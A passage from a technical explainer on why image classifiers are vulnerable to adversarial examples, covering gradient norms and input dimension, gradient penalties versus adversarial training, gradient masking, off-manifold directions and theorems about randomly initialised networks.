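The proof uses the fact that the derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all the paths through the network from that value to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU along it is inactive. In the expected square of this derivative, the products of different paths average to zero, which leaves only each path's expected squared contribution. That contribution is a product with one factor of 1/n for each neuron along the path, where n is the neuron's number of inputs. The factor is the variance of the weight, 2/n, times the one-half probability that the ReLU is active.

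That product is also the probability of following the path in a random walk that starts at the logit and moves back through the network, choosing one of each neuron's inputs at random. The walk must end at some pixel value, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. The expected squared L2 norm of the gradient is therefore 1, whatever the network's depth or layer sizes. If all pixel values have the same pattern of connections, each contributes an equal share of that expected squared norm, 1/d, so the typical gradient entry is 1/√d, as in the worked example.

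The √d growth holds for every Lp attack if the budget allows the same change per pixel at each picture size. An L2 budget must then grow as √d, because a perturbation of fixed size per pixel has a larger L2 norm when there are more pixels. Starting with smaller weights would not easily avoid this growth, because the signal would fade as it passed through a deep network and training would fail.

The theorem applies to almost any ordinary convolutional or fully connected network, but there are exceptions. Residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, don't satisfy its assumption about weights, though the team expected the same principles to extend to them. Average pooling replaces a group of n values with their mean, so its weights are fixed at 1/n rather than random with a size of about 1/√n, which makes the gradient smaller. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling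 were harder to fool than similar networks without it, but by less than the theory predicts. Their gradients had grown about tenfold during training.

The theorem applies only before training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks too. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. The average L1 norm of the loss gradient and the networks' vulnerability both still grew in proportion to √d. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same. Sufficiently strong adversarial training removed the growth.

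### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear argument considers only the change in the output and not the size of the output itself. If the number of pixels d increases while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the sum of weights times pixels grows in proportion to d, just as the change does. The attack then has to overcome a larger output, so its relative effect stays the same.

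They tested this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and adding a little noise. At each size, they trained a linear support vector machine to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required L2 perturbations of 4.6 for the small images and about 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels made the classifier hardly any easier to fool.

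Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Following its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, so by the time the label changes, a person would agree that the picture no longer belongs to its original class. The problem has 10,000 dimensions and the classifier is linear, so high dimension and linearity together are not enough to cause adversarial examples. They propose instead that class boundaries lie close to the data because the boundaries tilt along directions in which images hardly vary.

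The best reply is that the lead does not always grow with d. It does in the black-and-white problem, because all the important weights line up with the difference between the classes, so their contributions add up. With random weights, the contributions to the output mostly cancel, as random noise does, while an attacker's changes still add up.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved this for networks with one hidden layer and random weights, over a wide range of layer widths. For inputs of length √d, the output and the L2 norm of its gradient are both typically around 1, so a single gradient step of length about 1 is very likely to flip the output's sign. Ignoring constant factors, the step is 1/√d as long as the input, or 1/388 for the photograph. The paper also proved that the gradient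 hardly changes over this distance, so the network is close to linear there. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to a broader class of activation functions, the operations that neurons apply to their sums.

These theorems counter the claim that the attack's relative effect can never grow with dimension. They don't show that linearity is sufficient, and they apply to untrained networks.

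Neither enlargement experiment added useful detail to the pictures, yet the convolutional networks became easier to fool and the linear classifier did not. When a classifier receives k copies of a pixel, it can give each copy 1/k of the original weight. Its answers stay the same, and so does the damage an attacker can do with a given change per pixel. A support vector machine tends to find this solution because its training penalises large weights. A network's randomly initialised weights shrink only by a factor of √k, and ordinary training evidently doesn't correct this. So the extra vulnerability in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment came from the networks and their training.

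But higher resolution usually adds real detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, therefore shrank large pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. They used photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them. At each size they trained four kinds of network, with and without defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

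If the lead and the gradient's L2 norm stayed the same, this figure would fall 39-fold from the smallest size to the largest, in line with the number of pixels. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 6-fold on food pictures and more than 20-fold on AI-generated ones. For undefended networks on those two collections, it fell by anywhere from about 6-fold to about 130-fold. Larger pictures were clearly easier to attack, but the size of the effect varied too much to confirm a √d law for trained networks in general.

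According to another group of theories, high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier if each class spreads widely through image space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny share of that space, and that the share shrinks as resolution rises, so these theorems don't show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for real images. They left open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is mainly responsible. Salvatore and colleagues list linearity as one of several proposed explanations and call the geometric reasons for adversarial examples mysterious.

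### When one step is not enough

The derivation treats the loss as linear, which is exact only for vanishingly small perturbations. For the toy classifier, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the predicted rise in loss is 0.093 and the true rise is 0.103. With a budget of 0.5, the predicted rise is 0.47 and the true rise is 0.73. The error grows because the loss curves upwards as the classifier's confidence in the right answer falls.

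One step still finds the worst perturbation for the toy classifier, since its logits are linear and the direction of its loss gradient never changes. In a deep network the direction does change, because altering the picture switches some ReLUs on and others off. *Adversarial Machine Learning Phases of Matter*, a 2019 paper that applies these attacks to physics data, explains that a large single step can do badly because the gradient may change significantly during the step. By the end, some pixel values may be moving in a direction that now lowers the loss.

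Adversarial training usually uses an iterated attack, which avoids much of this problem by recomputing the gradient after every small step. The standard version, projected gradient descent, often starts from a random point within the budget. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), the repeated steps and random starts make it much more effective than the fast gradient sign method, especially against robust models.

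Mądry and colleagues found direct evidence that the gradient at the unaltered picture becomes a poorer guide as perturbations grow. When they allowed larger perturbations, the successful ones matched that gradient less closely. Some had a negative dot product with it, so the linear approximation would wrongly predict that they lower the loss. The researchers also showed that networks trained only against one-step attacks can remain vulnerable to attacks with several steps.

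A defence can also hide the gradient, for example by making the output almost flat around each picture but leaving it steep a little further away. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite 2018 work by Anish Athalye and others that broke such defences by reconstructing an approximate gradient. So a small input gradient at a picture doesn't guarantee that the network will give the same answer for every picture within the budget.

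## How much of the vulnerability do large gradients account for?

To a first approximation, an attack raises the loss by the perturbation budget times the gradient norm. If large gradients are the main cause of adversarial examples, networks with larger gradients should be easier to fool, and shrinking a network's gradients should make it more robust. Experiments mostly support both predictions.

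### Do networks with larger gradients fail more often?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The networks had the same design but differed in the defence used or its strength. The researchers attacked them with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 steps out of 255, and recorded the share of pictures whose label changed. When they plotted this share against the average norm of the loss gradient, the networks fell almost on a single curve, whatever the defence. Other attacks gave higher or lower shares, but the share still grew almost in proportion to the norm.

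This relationship is very close, but it was measured with one network design, small pictures and tiny perturbations. The gradient is also better at ranking networks by vulnerability than at predicting how much an attack will raise the loss. In the same team's experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack could change each value by only 0.08% of the range, a fifth of the gap between adjacent pixel values, yet the loss rose by about twice as much as the gradient at the unaltered picture predicted.

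Gradients measured on training pictures make a network look safer than it is. In the experiments on enlarged pictures, the average gradient norm on the training pictures fell steadily after about 50 passes through the data and stopped depending on picture size. On test pictures, the norm kept rising and was still larger for larger pictures. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that, away from its training pictures, a network tends to return to the gradient norm it had before training.

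Confidence probably explains part of the gap. As the toy classifier showed, the loss gradient shrinks as a model becomes more confident in the right answer, so a network that is almost certain about its training pictures has small loss gradients there, even if its logits are still steep. Confident mistakes on test pictures produce large loss gradients. This fits the team's observation that the test loss rose late in training while the test error rate was still falling. Stopping training at the lowest test loss gave slightly less accurate networks that were considerably harder to fool.

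### How large are the gradients on ImageNet?

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the L1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and of Swin, a newer transformer design that comes in several sizes. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The last two columns below give the predicted rise in the loss, which is each norm multiplied by a budget of 4/255.

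| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Mean L1 norm | Predicted rise, 0-to-1 pixels | Predicted rise, rescaled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.4% | 0.0% | 3,013 | 47 | 210 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Swin-B, standard | 84.8% | 0.0% | 3,892 | 61 | 271 |
| Swin-B, robust | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Swin-L, standard | 86.1% | 0.0% | 2,408 | 38 | 168 |
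| Swin-L, robust | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

There are two predictions because the team did not give the pixel units for these norms. ImageNet networks usually receive pixel values divided by their standard deviation, about 0.225. A change of 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale then becomes about 0.07, which makes the predicted rise 4.4 times as large. The team's training formula divides the maximum pixel change by 0.225, so the rescaled figures are probably right. The ratio between standard and robust networks doesn't depend on the units, and ranges from about 50 for ResNet-50 to about 100 for Swin-B.

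The predictions for the standard networks can't be taken literally. A network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability has a loss of 6.9. Raising the loss by 47 would push the probability of the correct class below 10⁻²⁰, and raising it by 210 would push that probability far lower. The linear formula fails here because a standard network's gradient changes almost as soon as the input does.

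For Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues divided the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction by the length of the gradient. The ratio averaged around 10,000 for the standard network, although it varied enormously between pictures. At a ratio of 10,000, the gradient can change by its own length within a distance of about 0.0001. A perturbation that moves every value by 4/255 has an L2 length of about 6, or more on rescaled pixels. So the standard network's gradient norm shows that the loss starts to climb very steeply, but not how far it climbs. When the team followed an attack step by step, the average loss quickly passed 6.9.

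The same curvature measure was about 2 for the robust networks. The linear formula is much less misleading for them, but it's still rough because both the loss and the gradient norm rose considerably along the attack.

The team also compared pictures within each network, using an attack of ten small steps. For the robust Swin-B, the mean gradient norm was 11 on pictures that survived and 76 on the rest. These averages are consistent with the overall mean only if "the rest" includes pictures that the network already got wrong before the attack, which make up more than half of that group. The loss gradient tends to be large on such pictures because the correct class has a low probability, so the gap is not clean evidence for the gradient explanation.

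### What happens if training penalises the gradient?

Adversarial training shrinks gradients, but it might make networks robust in some other way and shrink the gradients as a by-product. A more direct test is to penalise the gradient during training without showing the network any attacked pictures.

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced such a penalty in 1991, long before adversarial examples were a concern. They wanted networks to do better on new data, and argued that making them slightly less sensitive to their input would help. Their method, double backpropagation, computes the input gradient in one backward pass and adds its size to the loss. A second backward pass then computes how each weight affects that size, so that training can reduce it.

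To first order, adversarial training does the same thing. Suppose that training gives equal weight to each picture x and its attacked copy x + δ. The loss for the pair is

½ [loss(x) + loss(x + δ)]

If δ is the worst L-infinity perturbation within the budget ε, the linear approximation gives

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε‖g‖₁

where g is the loss gradient at x. Substituting this into the first expression leaves

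loss(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

So training on these attacks amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient. The penalty's weight is ε/2, or ε if training uses only attacked pictures. For L2 attacks, the penalty is on the L2 norm.

The match is close in the toy classifier. At the picture (0.6, 0.4), the loss is 0.371. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 raises it to 0.474, so the average of the two is 0.423. The penalty formula gives 0.371 + 0.05 × 0.93, or 0.418.

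Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this equivalence and tested it on their CIFAR-10 networks. At matching strengths, the penalty and the corresponding adversarial training produced nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Adversarial training with an iterated attack also gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Penalising either the L1 or the L2 norm of the gradient lowered the other, so a defence against one kind of attack helped against the other kind.

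At larger budgets the penalty did less well. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, penalised the squared norm of the gradient. They avoided double backpropagation by comparing the loss at each picture with the loss a short step away, in a direction set by the gradient. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks fooled their best penalised network on 58.7% of pictures, compared with 46.0% with adversarial training and 98.9% with no defence. The penalised network made fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures than the adversarially trained one, 9.0% against 16.3%, and took less than half as long to train. On ImageNet the gain almost disappeared at that budget. Attacks succeeded 95.9% of the time, even though an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

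Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got a much better result on ImageNet in 2024 by training Swin-B with an L1 penalty. Both defended networks below started from a network that had already undergone ordinary training.

| Training of Swin-B | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

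Against perturbations of up to 4/255, the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, although the network was never trained on attacked pictures. This is the best evidence that large gradients cause most of the vulnerability that researchers know how to remove. The penalty also took only 63% as long per batch as adversarial training, which had to run a three-step attack on every batch.

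The gradient penalty also flattened the loss around each picture, so its effect on robustness doesn't show that the size of the gradient is all that matters. A measure of the loss's curvature fell from around 10,000 to about 2, as it did with adversarial training. The penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average L2 gradient norm at unaltered pictures, 0.31, but their robust accuracy differed by 4.5 percentage points. As an attack moved away from the unaltered picture, the penalised network's gradient and curvature grew faster, which also explains why its disadvantage is tiny at a budget of 1/255 and grows with the budget.

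### Why did the penalty fail with ReLU?

Earlier attempts to use the penalty on large collections of pictures had worked poorly, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the problem to ReLU. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but curve smoothly near zero, where ReLU has a sharp corner. The swap initially cut accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each version briefly before applying the defences. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures, then under AutoAttack at 4/255.

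| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9%, then 6.8% | 59.5%, then 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3%, then 30.0% | 59.3%, then 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8%, then 30.6% | 60.6%, then 33.4% |

In a ReLU network, the logit gradients jump whenever a ReLU switches on or off. Reducing a gradient penalty requires calculating how a small change in the weights would alter those gradients. Derivatives don't capture the jumps, so following them may fail to lower the penalty. With GELU or SiLU, the gradients don't jump. Adversarial training needs only the loss itself at the attacked picture, which may be why the choice of activation hardly affected it.

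The penalty can still help ReLU networks, as it did on CIFAR-10 for Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and for Finlay and Oberman. The first team tested a much smaller budget, and the second compared losses at two separate points, which can detect a jump between them. On ImageNet, the 2024 penalty also needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a very low initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training. Without these, performance crashed even in smooth networks.

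### Can gradients help without a penalty on their size?

Standard and robust networks also have large gradients in different parts of the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured edge strength at each pixel as the squared horizontal change in brightness plus the squared vertical change. In the standard Swin-B, gradient size had a correlation of −0.45 with edge strength (both on a logarithmic scale), so the gradient tended to be larger in flat areas. In the adversarially trained and penalised networks, the correlation was +0.56.

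To test whether this pattern is only a side effect of robustness, the team trained a Swin-B to make its logit gradients point in the same direction as the edge map. The training rule did not limit the gradients' length. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved, and classified 76.8% of unaltered images correctly.

The team concluded that gradients that look like the image directly cause robustness, but their failed attempts suggest that smoothness across neighbouring pixels may matter more than being near an edge. When they matched only the absolute size of the gradient to the edges, the network learned the pattern but was not robust. Its gradient kept flipping between positive and negative from one pixel to the next. A signed gradient that matches the edge map can't flip like this, because edge strength is never negative. The robust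 network's gradient norm probably fell as well, even though the training rule did not constrain it, because a network with a norm in the thousands could hardly keep 35% accuracy at this budget. A version that tried to align the loss gradient instead made no progress in training.

### Why a small gradient doesn't guarantee safety

Finlay and Oberman worked out what else a network needs. In terms of the correct class's lead over its closest rival, no perturbation within the budget ε can change the answer if

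lead > ε × (dual norm of the lead's gradient) + (error of the linear approximation)

A small gradient therefore helps only if the lead is large and the linear approximation is accurate throughout the perturbation budget. A defence that shrinks the gradient doesn't improve robustness if it shrinks the lead by the same factor.

The toy classifier shows that shrinking the loss gradient need not make a classifier more robust. Suppose we divide both of its logits by 1,000. The loss gradient at (0.6, 0.4) becomes several hundred times smaller, but the cat's lead shrinks too, and the same perturbation of length 0.36 still brings the picture to the boundary.

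If we multiply the original logits by 1,000 instead, the cat's lead is 800 and the probability of "dog" is e⁻⁸⁰⁰. That is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the computed loss gradient is then exactly zero, which is called saturation. The fast gradient sign method would leave the picture unchanged, so the classifier would seem perfectly robust. But the scaling doesn't change the label of any picture, so the perturbation of length 0.36 still works. An attacker can find it immediately by following the gradient of the lead, which is (2,000, −1,000).

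Saturation is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist close to the original input. Other defences mask gradients by rounding the input, which makes most derivatives zero, or by adding randomness, which makes them unreliable. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, because attacks designed for them often succeed.

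Researchers check for masking with attacks that don't depend on the model's own gradients. The network trained with the 2024 penalty passed these checks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that its accuracy was 54% when the attack used its own gradients and 63.6% when the perturbations were made on the adversarially trained network instead. If masking had been protecting the penalised network, the perturbations made on the other network should have lowered its accuracy more. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 points.

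In the same paper, small gradients on some pictures did not protect the standard ResNet-50. The ten-step attack failed on 25 of the 10,000 pictures (0.25%). Their average gradient norm was 0.03, compared with 3,021 for the others. The linear formula predicts that an attack at 4/255 would raise the loss on these 25 by at most about 0.002, which would make them far safer than the pictures that survived in the robust networks. But AutoAttack brought the accuracy to 0.00%, so it fooled the network on all 25.

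The team cited the low gradient norms of surviving pictures as support for the link between small gradients and robustness. For this network, the low norms instead suggest that the weaker attack failed because it had almost no gradient to follow, not because the network was robust on those pictures. Saturation is the likely cause, though the paper doesn't report how confident the network was. The standard Swin networks don't show this pattern. The pictures that survived the weaker attack on those networks had average norms of 546 and 286, and AutoAttack fooled the networks on all of them too.

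Adversarial training can fail in a similar way if it uses only a one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested this kind of training on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, it worked, giving 61.6% robust accuracy. With a budget of 8/255, the network classified 84.9% of unaltered pictures correctly but 0.0% under AutoAttack. If the first-order equivalence still held at the larger budget, the training would have acted as a gradient penalty and given some protection.

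Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. One-step training uses a single point near each picture, so the network can learn to classify that point correctly and still misclassify others within the budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this on ImageNet, where a Swin network partway through one-step training had 52% accuracy against the one-step attack and 9.8% against a 100-step attack.

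### How robust are the best models now?

The best results come from training that covers the whole perturbation budget, not just the gradient at the unaltered image. Huang and colleagues note that all the competitive models on RobustBench use adversarial training. The top ImageNet model in Bunzel's review reaches 62.12%, about ten points more than the 2024 gradient penalty. At 8/255, the best robust accuracy is 44.78% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.28% on CIFAR-10. These are the leaderboard's records, and better results may exist elsewhere.

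Robust models are still less accurate than standard ones on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each robust model with a standard one of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Much of the recent progress has come from extra training pictures. The leading method, which Huang and colleagues build on, adds synthetic pictures from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They used up to 50 million synthetic pictures for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 real training pictures. The extra pictures counter robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures gets worse during training while the training loss keeps falling.

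## Why do trained networks have large gradients where natural images hardly vary?

Ordinary training produces large input gradients even though classifying images does not require them. Adversarial training can make a network's input gradients 50 to 100 times smaller and still leave a usable classifier.

These gradients can be expected to point mostly in off-manifold directions, because most directions are off-manifold. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated that CIFAR-10 images vary locally in between 9 and 32 of 3,072 directions, depending on the estimation method. Even a gradient with a random direction would therefore have about 99% of its squared length off-manifold. This doesn't explain why the off-manifold part is so long. Proposed explanations include gaps in the training data, the random weights that a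 network starts with, the packing of many features into few neurons, and the size of the region that a network assigns to each class.

### Directions that the training pictures never test

Tanay and Griffin's proposal was that class boundaries tilt until they lie close to the data, along directions in which images hardly vary. A two-pixel example shows how this can happen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the first pixel is 0.7 in every cat picture and 0.3 in every dog picture, while the second pixel is always 0.5. Two classifiers answer "cat" whenever their lead is positive:

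- upright: lead = x₁ − 0.5
- tilted: lead = (x₁ − 0.5) + 10(x₂ − 0.5)

The second term of the tilted classifier is zero for every real picture, so both classifiers give every cat a lead of 0.2 and every dog a lead of −0.2. Their outputs would match on any amount of such data. But the gradient is (1, 0) for the upright classifier and (1, 10) for the tilted one. An attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.2 to fool the upright classifier and only 0.02 to fool the tilted one, nearly all of it in the pixel that never varies.

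With more unused pixels, no single weight has to be large. A thousand unused pixels, each with a weight of 0.32, tilt the boundary as much as one unused pixel with a weight of 10.

This shows that training data can leave a tilted boundary unpunished. It doesn't show why training would produce one.

### Weights that training never corrects

One answer is that the gradients in these directions are already large before training begins. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved this for a simple case in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and a single output, whose sign gives the class. Each neuron's weights start at random values with variance 1/d and are trained by gradient descent, while the output weights stay fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. All the training images lie exactly in a linear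 subspace, so they have no component in the remaining ℓ directions.

The argument takes four steps:

1. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training pictures.
2. The training pictures have no component in the ℓ unused directions, so the neuron's weights in those directions keep their random initial values.
3. At any picture on the subspace, the input gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weights, each multiplied by its output weight. In the unused directions, this is a sum of k random vectors, where k is the number of active neurons.
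4. Each of those vectors has a squared length of about ℓ/d, which the output weight divides by m. Random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so their squared lengths add up to about kℓ/(md).

The off-manifold part of the gradient therefore has length about √(kℓ/(md)). By the theorem, its length is at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For MNIST digits confined to 32 of their 784 dimensions, with half the neurons active, the typical length is 0.69. Training on more pictures from the same subspace would not reduce it.

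A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so the team proved separately that one exists. They took the part of each neuron's weights that lies in the unused directions, then built a single direction by adding these parts for neurons with negative output weights and subtracting them for neurons with positive ones. Moving a picture along this direction increases the activations of the active neurons with negative output weights without increasing those of the neurons with positive ones. The same direction works for every picture on the subspace, and only the sign and length of the step change. If the picture has length √d, the step can be far shorter than that, at least for the training pictures closest to the boundary.

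This second theorem applies only when there are many more unused directions than neurons. For MNIST, this condition would allow at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

The mechanism suggests two remedies. The first is to start the network with smaller weights. If their variance is about 1/d² instead of 1/d, the off-manifold gradient is at most 1/√d, or 0.036 for MNIST. The second is to include weight decay in training. Nothing else acts on the weights in the unused directions, so they shrink exponentially there. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, about 37,000 steps would bring the gradient below the same limit.

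The team tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using random points on a 28-dimensional sphere and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. With smaller starting weights, attacks needed larger perturbations, both when they could use any direction and when they were restricted to directions off the subspace containing the data. Attacks confined to that subspace were about as easy as before, as the theory predicts.

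Real images fit the assumptions only roughly. In CIFAR-10, the 216 most variable directions hold 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 hold the remaining 5%. Training corrects the weights in those 2,856 directions only slowly, because each correction is proportional to the images' component there. The image manifold is also curved rather than flat, and the team left that case open.

### What happens with longer training?

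Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights would stop mattering if training ran to convergence. They rely on a 2020 theorem by Lyu and Li about networks trained indefinitely with the usual loss. As training continues, the weights that fit the data grow without limit, and the network approaches one whose weights are combinations of training pictures and so have no component in unused directions. The leftover weights become negligible by comparison, though they don't shrink. In the two-pixel example, raising the first weight from 1 to 1,000 while the second stays at 10 makes the boundary almost upright again.

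In practice nobody trains for that long. Melamed and colleagues point out that the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the network's output grows, so training effectively stops once the output is moderately large. Haldar and colleagues accept that leftover weights matter in finite training, but don't think they are the main cause.

Their alternative explanation is that networks learn off-manifold weights, meaning weights in directions where natural images hardly vary. In their model, images form clusters, and each cluster varies in the same few directions. Each cluster also has a small random offset with a component in every direction of image space. The offset is the same for every image in a cluster, so it weakly indicates which cluster an image belongs to, and a network trained to convergence puts weight on it.

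They proved that such a network classifies typical new pictures correctly but has adversarial examples near each of them. As the number of off-manifold directions grows, the total L2 length of the off-manifold change needed to change the network's classification levels off, while the change per pixel shrinks towards zero.

Several experiments fit this account. In simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions, a larger share of each unrestricted attack lay off the manifold as input dimensions were added. Starting with smaller weights or using weight decay helped only slightly. Grey borders around MNIST digits, which add pixels but no information, made convolutional networks easier to fool.

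The team also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. Increasing the resolution from 64 to 320 pixels per side multiplied the number of pixel values by 25, but one estimate of the pictures' intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. The networks classified about 99% of unaltered pictures correctly, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

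None of these tests distinguishes learned offsets from leftover weights for real photographs. The simulations come closest, but their data come from the team's own model, which has offsets built in.

### Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold

Off-manifold directions can't explain every adversarial example. Salvatore and colleagues cite 2019 work by David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele that found some on the manifold. Haldar and colleagues also prove that every typical picture has an on-manifold perturbation that changes the network's answer.

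They reply that people can usually see on-manifold attacks, because an attack that changes the network's answer from 5 to 3 tends to make the image look like a 3. This fits their bounds for the L-infinity norm, under which only off-manifold perturbations become arbitrarily small. For the L2 norm, their bound on on-manifold perturbations is similar to or slightly smaller than the off-manifold bound. The manifold account therefore works best for faint changes spread over many pixels.

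### Networks are steep before training

If training barely changes some of the initial weights, the steepness of untrained networks is relevant to trained ones. Bubeck and colleagues proved a theorem about random networks with one hidden layer, and other researchers extended it to deeper fully connected networks. Convolutional networks were harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights across the image.

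*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives a short proof, based on rotations, that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples. Random weights have no preferred direction, so feeding one picture to many random networks is equivalent to feeding many rotated copies of the picture to one network. If every activation function is odd, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so each of the two answers goes to half of the rotated copies. In high dimensions, any set that contains half of all rotations lies close to almost every other rotation, so almost every copy is close to one that gets the opposite answer.

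The proof covers networks of any depth with odd activations and a convolutional first layer. Daniely also proved a version for convolutional ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers. Neither result gives a way to find the perturbation.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a single gradient step finds one with a probability of at least 95%. Ignoring constant factors, its length is 1/√N of the input's length, where N is the total number of input values. The core of their argument uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

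- The output at the picture is no larger than some constant a.
- The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout that distance. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. The formal proof replaces this continuous descent with one step.

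This theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen too quickly, and smooth activations, which rules out ReLU. Both it and Daniely's ReLU theorem require the number of channels at each position to grow with the logarithm of the picture size. A photograph has three colour channels however large it is, so neither theorem strictly covers ordinary photographs at high resolution.

The larger gap in the random-weights explanation is that a useful network has been trained. Melamed and colleagues' theorem partly closes this gap by showing how random weights can survive training. But these surviving weights seem to be only part of the explanation. In one of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, gradients grew about tenfold during training, so training must add steepness as well as preserve it.

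Perturbations also transfer between networks. If two networks have independent starting weights, what remains of those weights after training is unrelated, so a perturbation that exploits these remnants in one network should affect the other no more than noise does. But Szegedy and colleagues' amplified perturbations caused far more errors than noise did in a network trained on different digits. Most of those errors must come from something both networks learned.

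### Many features in few dimensions

Superposition is a candidate for that shared cause. A hidden layer represents a picture as a list of activations, and many researchers think of each feature the network has learned, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of possible activations. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, which means that activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

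Interference stays small on natural pictures because each one activates few features. Suppose a "dog" feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, some positively and some negatively. A natural picture that activates five of them at strength 1 typically changes the "dog" reading by 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22. The network can learn a threshold that ignores interference of this size. An attacker instead changes all 100 features by only 0.1 each, choosing each sign to match the overlap. These changes add up, as small pixel changes do, and shift the "dog" reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, even though the vector of feature changes is less than half as long as the natural picture's.

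Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested it further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100. Features can overlap more when they are rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features were active. They trained 30 such networks and attacked each with a perturbation 10% as long as an average input.

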